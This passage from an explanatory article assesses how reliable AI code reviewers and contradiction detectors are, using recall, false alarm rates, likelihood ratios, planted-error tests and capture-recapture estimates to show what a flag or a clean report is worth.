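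| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36% | 56% | 2.4 | 60% |

Opus 5 wrote twice as many findings as Sol, which gave it more chances to find the bug. But it also led when only the top finding counted, so the extra findings don't fully explain its lead. The prompt, the surrounding software and the choice of bugs evidently affect which model catches more.

Yang and colleagues did not measure precision, but the independent Code Review Bench, run by the company Martian, measures both precision and recall. Butler (2026), who writes for Greptile, reports in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* that the company's tool had the best scores in July, with 76.2% precision and 50.6% recall. According to CodeAnt AI's *AI Code Review*, the benchmark tracks which comments developers act on in real pull requests, so its precision is more comparable to OpenAI's 52.7% than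 to CodeRabbit's 31.6%.

### How much of the silence is chosen

Comparing the two prompts in the study by Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many misses come from asking for only the important findings. The comprehensive prompt raised recall by about five or six percentage points for three of the four models, but made no real difference for Opus 5, which already reported a lot. Even with the comprehensive prompt, the models' top five findings left out 29% to 40% of the bugs.

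So the instruction to be selective explains only a small part of the misses in this test. Training could explain some of the rest, since a prompt may not fully undo a trained tendency to comment less. But records of the runs suggest that many of the misses were failures to understand the code. Across six leading models, 95.6% of the runs opened the file that contained the bug and 80.2% reported something about that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. In nearly a quarter of the runs, the model commented on the right file but did not identify the bug.

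Some models relied on what the programmer had written about the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved the change, although the code and the description it contradicted were both in plain view.

Recall was up to 25.5 percentage points lower on two large private projects, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. More comments would not help much if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise a bug.

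### The bugs that nobody counts

Companies that deploy automated reviewers mostly report how often developers accept the comments. This only roughly measures usefulness. Developers ignore some correct comments, and how many they ignore depends on the tool. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), valid comments by people led to a change 60% of the time, while for automated tools the rate ranged from 0.9% to 19.2%. Tools that attached their comments to specific pieces of code did better.

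A change to the code does not prove that the developer fixed the problem either. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. Reformatting the code makes the reviewer's comment outdated but leaves the bug in place. A first repair rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In simulated histories of small programs, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. How often this happens in real projects is unknown.

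Even a perfect measure of acceptance would give no information about recall, since a missed bug has no comment for anyone to accept.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows how far precision can exceed recall. It tested reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with a known bug. 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems found about a third. The language models that graded the comments had instructions to be lenient, so the 78.0% may be too high, but that does not affect the low recall. The other systems tested used older models without tools, so newer ones would probably do better.

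Feedback from users may also push reviewers towards silence. Anthropic puts a thumbs up and a thumbs down on every comment and uses the totals to tune its reviewer. A developer can penalise a wrong comment this way, but has nothing to click when the reviewer misses a bug. If a company relied mainly on such ratings, its reviewer would tend to comment less. In the talk, Trębacz raised a broader worry that practical metrics could favour what is measurable over the worst cases.

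A reviewer's misses can be counted only after the bugs turn up. OpenAI reports that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix, which is encouraging, but it gives no figure, and other things may have changed at the same time. Yang and colleagues traced later repairs back to the changes that introduced the bugs. This gives a usable list of missed bugs, but it leaves out those nobody has found yet.

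### Trusting a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They want developers to see the reviewer as one layer of defence that supports careful judgement. In the talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer in this way.

High precision could make the problem worse. If a reviewer's comments are nearly always right, a developer may come to trust its silence just as much, even though the company reduced the number of comments by accepting more missed errors. None of these studies tests whether developers do this.

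The risk is greater if the same model writes and reviews the code, as in Codex, because it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. OpenAI says its reviewer has so far remained about as effective on Codex's code, but also that it has no clean way to measure this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote.

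If Anthropic's Code Review crashes or runs out of time, it posts no findings and does not block the change. The status line shows the error, but a developer who looks only for comments could mistake the failed review for a clean one.

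## What a flag and a clean report are worth

Someone who receives a flag or a clean report wants to know how likely the text is to contain a contradiction. Readers can't get this probability for other texts from precision on a benchmark, because precision depends on the base rate the researchers chose. They can instead estimate it by combining likelihood ratios with the base rate of contradictions in their own documents.

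### From test results to probabilities

A likelihood ratio compares how often a verdict occurs when there is a contradiction with how often it occurs when there is none:

likelihood ratio of a flag = recall / false alarm rate

likelihood ratio of a clean report = (1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate)

A ratio of 1 means the verdict carries no information. A flag is stronger evidence the further its ratio is above 1, and a clean report is stronger evidence the closer its ratio is to 0.

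The ratios apply to odds rather than probabilities. The odds of a contradiction are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't, so a probability of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

In the test by Gokul and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had a recall of 56.6% and a false alarm rate of about 4.9%. A flag from this model multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about 11.6, and a clean report multiplies them by about 0.46. What that means in practice depends on how common contradictions are:

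| Texts that contain a contradiction | Chance of one after a flag | Chance of one after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5%, as in the test | 95% | 43% |
| 5% | 38% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5% |

The model's flags are reliable on the test collection, but most of them would be wrong in a collection where only one document in twenty contains a contradiction.

Clean reports are more often correct when contradictions are rarer, mostly because there are fewer contradictions to miss. At a base rate of 5%, a reader who assumed that every text was sound would be wrong 5% of the time. Relying on a clean report reduces that to 2.3%.

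These percentages are imprecise because they rest on about 34 false alarms among 700 clean sets. The actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from 3.5% to 6.7%. At a base rate of 5%, the chance that a flagged set contains a contradiction would then be between 31% and 46%.

Many papers report precision but no false alarm rate. Readers can still calculate the likelihood ratio of a flag by dividing the odds for the precision by the odds for the test's base rate. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a precision of 95.1% gives odds of 19.4 and a base rate of 62.5% gives odds of 1.67, so the likelihood ratio is again 11.6.

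### Strong flags and weak clean reports

The same calculation works for other tests in which researchers measured both rates. The last two columns assume that 5% of the checked items are faulty.

| Detector and task | Recall | False alarm rate | Ratio, flag | Ratio, clean report | Chance of error after flag | Chance of error after clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step, retrieved documents | 19.8% | 0.4% | 46 | 0.81 | 71% | 4.1% |
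| Claude Opus 4.6, wrong page in a legal citation | 36.5% | 4.1% | 8.9 | 0.66 | 32% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o, self-contradictions in documents | 76.3% | 39.9% | 1.9 | 0.39 | 9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o, same documents, after reviewing its answer | 67.0% | 14.4% | 4.7 | 0.39 | 20% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4, invented code | 86.5% | 3.8% | 23 | 0.14 | 55% | 0.7% |

The tasks differ, so the table doesn't rank the models, but it does show that a detector's flags and clean reports can differ widely in reliability. A flag from Llama 3.3 70B is strong evidence of an error, but its clean reports are nearly worthless. GPT-4o's flags on the plain question mean little, but its clean reports are slightly more informative than Claude 3 Sonnet's. Llama's precision figure rests on only about three false alarms.

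Precise detectors that miss many errors give weak clean reports, because the ratio for a clean report can never fall below the miss rate. A detector with a recall of 40% leaves at least 60% of the original odds in place, even if it never raises a false alarm. To cut the odds to a tenth, it would need a recall of at least 90%. The ratio for a flag, by contrast, grows without limit as the false alarm rate approaches zero.

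The GPT-4o figures come from Tan and colleagues. In the second version, they showed the model its own answer and told it to keep the answer if it was very confident and otherwise to update it. This made its flags more than twice as informative and left its clean reports about as good as before. The same procedure lowered Llama 3.2 90B's recall from 61.6% to 26.7% and its false alarm rate from 25.4% to 11.9%, which made its flags slightly less informative and its clean reports much less so.

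A single ratio can also hide large differences between kinds of contradiction. A clean report from Claude 3 Sonnet multiplies the odds of a contradiction between two documents by about 0.18, but the odds of one within a single document by about 0.57. For Llama 3.3 70B with step-by-step reasoning, the single-document figure is 0.98, so its clean report is almost no evidence that a document is free of internal contradictions.

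A second flag on the same text from the same model adds much less evidence than an independent flag would, because repeated passes tend to repeat their mistakes. With Claude 3 Sonnet's ratio, two independent flags would multiply the odds by about 135 and raise a 5% chance to 88%.

### Long documents

Asking whether a long document contains any error is often pointless, because it probably does. In the professional documents that Lovering and colleagues used, GPT-5 raised an average of 2.6 flags per document besides the planted error. Graders judged about half of these to be real, which makes about 1.4 unplanted errors per document.

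GPT-5's recall on those errors is unknown. If it was 64%, the same as for the planted errors, the average document originally contained about 2.2 such errors and GPT-5 missed 0.8 of them. If it was 48%, the same as for the errors that authors had corrected in research papers, GPT-5 missed about 1.5.

A document with a clean report may still contain errors. Suppose that errors occur at random, with an average of 2.2 per document, and that the checker finds each one independently with a probability of 64%. The expected number of missed errors is then 0.8 whether the checker reports five errors or none, and 55% of documents with a clean report still contain at least one error. Real documents differ in how carefully people prepared them, so a clean report is some evidence that the checker missed fewer errors, but it still shouldn't be the last check on a 100-page document.

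### Checking a flag from its evidence

The low probability that a flag is correct matters less if the model quotes the conflicting passages, because the reader can then check them. Lovering and colleagues observe that inconsistencies are often "hard to find but easy to verify". In one of their examples, the text of a municipal document gives the town's free cash for 2023 as $32,813,163, and the table below it gives $38,813,163. Confirming that mismatch takes a few seconds, whereas experts told the researchers that checking the tables in one long financial report took four hours on average.

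This can make low precision acceptable. If Claude 3 Sonnet checked 1,000 texts, ten of which contained a contradiction, it would raise about six correct flags and 49 false ones. At two minutes per flag, a person could sort them in less than two hours.

Some flags are harder to judge. Another planted error in the same collection is a sentence that puts revenue due in more than a year under short-term liabilities, and a reader needs to know some accounting to see the problem. Even the experts who graded GPT-5's flags often disagreed at first, so seeing the evidence isn't always enough to tell whether a flag is right.

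The first thing to check is whether the quotations are in the document, since, as Lovering and colleagues note, a model returns them without their positions. A simple search can do this, but it should tolerate small differences because models don't always copy a sentence exactly. Tan and colleagues accepted a quotation if its wording was sufficiently similar to a sentence in the document.

When GPT-4o correctly said that a document contradicted itself, its quotations included the planted sentence 70% of the time. In the other cases, it had probably objected to something harmless, or perhaps to a real contradiction that nobody had planted. If a flag counts as correct only when it quotes the planted sentence, GPT-4o's precision falls from 64% to about 45%. GPT-4o quoted about two sentences whether it was right or wrong, so the number of quotations doesn't help identify mistakes.

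Tan and colleagues improved the evidence by deleting the quoted sentences from the document and asking again, until the model reported nothing more. The quotations then included the planted sentence in 83% of the correct verdicts, but the model quoted more than six sentences per document. A final step, in which the model had to pick out the truly inconsistent sentences, reduced the quotations to 2.3 sentences per document but also lowered the share of correct verdicts that included the planted sentence to 76%.

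The explanation that comes with a flag can also be wrong. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* reports a manual check of a sample of explanations from five detectors, 20 for each set of answers. The open models often gave wrong reasons even when their verdict was right. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus explained themselves better but still made mistakes, especially on maths problems. These models date from 2024 and newer ones probably do better, but the reader should still judge the two passages and treat the explanation as a hint about where the conflict lies.

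### Measuring recall by planting errors

Published recall figures may not apply to a reader's own contracts or reports. The most direct way to find out is to plant errors in a copy of a typical document, record where they are, and run the checker on it.

The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for which researchers planted 145 errors in manuscripts, gives examples that are easy to adapt:

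| Original wording | Planted wording | Where the conflict lies |
|---|---|---|
| "a 2.25× speed-up" | "a 2.5× speed-up" | The results still give 2.25× |
| "performs comparably to prior methods" | "consistently surpasses all prior methods" | The results don't support the stronger claim |
| "we train on distinct splits with no overlap" | "we train and evaluate on the same split" | The setup section still describes distinct splits |
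| "significantly outperforms the baseline" | The same words with "(p = 0.08)" added | By the usual standard, 0.08 is not significant |

The prompt should not say how many errors to expect, because that number can change how many the model reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven known language errors. The prompts overstated or understated the number of errors by two. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number than when given the lower one, almost the full difference of four. The two Gemini models' counts hardly changed, but they were too low under every prompt.

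The extra errors were often imaginary. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt didn't say how many there were. When the prompt said there were six, it listed "theirselves" again and added five unsupported claims, four of them about spaces that weren't there.

For the same reason, a tester has to check whether each flag matches the location of a planted error instead of comparing totals. When Yang told GPT-5.4 the true number of errors, its count-based F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but a score based on the actual corrections stayed at about 0.20.

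Planting twenty errors in a text gives only a rough estimate of a checker's recall. If the checker finds 12 of them, its measured recall is 60%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If it finds 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. Even a checker that finds all 20 could have a true recall as low as about 86%. To measure the false alarm rate, the tester also has to run the checker on the original text, without the planted errors, and grade each flag by hand.

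*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a small test in which a team reviewing research literature put errors into its own table of facts about ten sources and asked a model to check the table. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four pieces of random text. It missed 40 cells whose contents the team had swapped with others, and cited page numbers in support of the swapped entries. A clean report with citations therefore needs the same check as a flag.

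Planted errors also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. If the checker finds 12 of 20 planted errors and nine real ones, and if both kinds are equally hard to find, the document contains about 9/0.6 = 15 real errors, six of them still unfound. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) recounts critics' objection that programmers find planted defects much more easily than real ones. If so, the measured recall is too high and the estimate of 15 is too low.

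### Estimating what two passes missed

Another method, capture–recapture, needs no planted errors. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 for waterfowl. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If most animals in the second sample are marked, the first catch must have included most of the population. The method works for any search that two people or programs carry out separately.

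Suppose that one pass over a document finds 12 real contradictions, a second pass finds 10, and eight are on both lists:

| | Second pass found it | Second pass missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First pass found it | 8 | 4 |
| First pass missed it | 2 | unknown |

The second pass found eight of the 12 contradictions on the first list, which suggests a recall of two thirds. If its ten finds are two thirds of the total, there are 15 contradictions in all. The general formula is

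estimated total = (first pass × second pass) / found by both = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

The two passes found 14 different contradictions, so the estimate is that one remains.

With such small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 14.9 here, and it still works if the two lists have nothing in common. Webster and Kemp calculated that widely used estimates of this kind are often too small, even when the method's assumptions hold.

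The assumptions usually don't hold for contradictions. The formula requires that finding an error in one pass makes it no more likely that the other pass finds it too, but some errors are easy for every model and others are hard for every model. In the earlier example, a model catches half of the errors 75% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. If there are 40 errors, each pass finds about 16, and about 11 of those are the same. The formula gives a total of about 23. Since the two passes together found 21, there appear to be two errors left, but there are actually 19.

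Using two different models should help, but both can miss the same error. Comparing the systems' lists in Litvak's test would not have revealed the seven planted errors that every system missed.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, and their results confirm the bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because its assumptions aren't fully met. Briand and colleagues tested it on inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents with known natural defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others was typically off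 by 5% to 16%.

That is discouraging for someone with only two passes. In *Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues (2001) also found that reliable estimates become difficult or even impossible with few reviewers, though they had more success with methods that draw on experience from earlier reviews. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) were more positive because they asked an easier question, whether to inspect a document again. In their simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

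The estimate can also be too high, because the formula treats a false flag that appears on only one list as a real error that the other pass missed. Adding five false flags to each list in the example raises the counts to 17 and 15, with eight still shared, and raises the estimate from 15 to 32. Ecologists have the same problem when a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody can catch again, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. The reader should check the flags and remove the false ones before using the formula.

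An estimate can also be too high for reasons other than false flags. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* (2008) reports that on requirements documents from a university course, estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. In most cases, though, the errors that both passes miss will be the larger problem, so a high estimate of the remaining contradictions is a good reason to look again, but a low one is only weak reassurance.

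### Choosing an operating point

How readily a checker should flag depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost. OpenAI's rule for code review weighs these costs for a single comment. A user who has to choose between two prompts or settings can compare their results on the same test documents instead:

The broader setting is better if (extra contradictions found × harm from a miss) is greater than (extra false alarms × harm from a false alarm).

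Suppose the invented model from the beginning checks a contract with 100 sections, five of which contain a contradiction. Its original, strict setting has 40% recall and 2.5% false alarms, while the broad setting, the halfway cut-off, has about 80% recall and 20% false alarms. A missed contradiction in the contract might take up 3,000 minutes of lawyers' time, and a false alarm 10 minutes. In a casual draft with the same length and number of contradictions, a miss might take 10 minutes to correct later, and a false alarm might take up three minutes.

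| | Strict setting | Broad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions found, of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms | 2.4 | 19 |
| Cost for the contract | 9,024 minutes | 3,190 minutes |
| Cost for the casual draft | 37 minutes | 67 minutes |

The broad setting finds two more contradictions and raises about 17 more false alarms, or roughly eight for each extra find. It is worth using if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. That is true of the contract, where a miss is 300 times as bad, but not of the draft, where it is only about three times as bad. Leaving the draft unchecked would lose 50 minutes to its five contradictions, which is less than using the broad setting would lose.

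This rule needs only counts, so it also works when a model lists errors and nobody can calculate a false alarm rate. But the counts have to come from documents with a realistic share of errors. If only one section in 100 contained a contradiction, the broad setting would raise about 43 false alarms for each extra contradiction it found. It would still be worth using on the contract, but the case against using it on the draft would be even stronger.

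If the threshold can take any value, signal detection theory gives the best one. The earlier formula for the criterion treated both mistakes as equally bad, and adding their costs turns it into

c = ln( ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ) / d′

For the draft, the best c is about 1.0, close to the strict setting's 1.1. For the contract, it is −1.6, which means flagging more than three quarters of the sound sections. A lawyer who followed up all those flags would read nearly the whole contract. Since missing a contradiction in the contract is so much worse than raising a false alarm, the lawyer should read all of it and use the flags to decide which sections need the closest attention.
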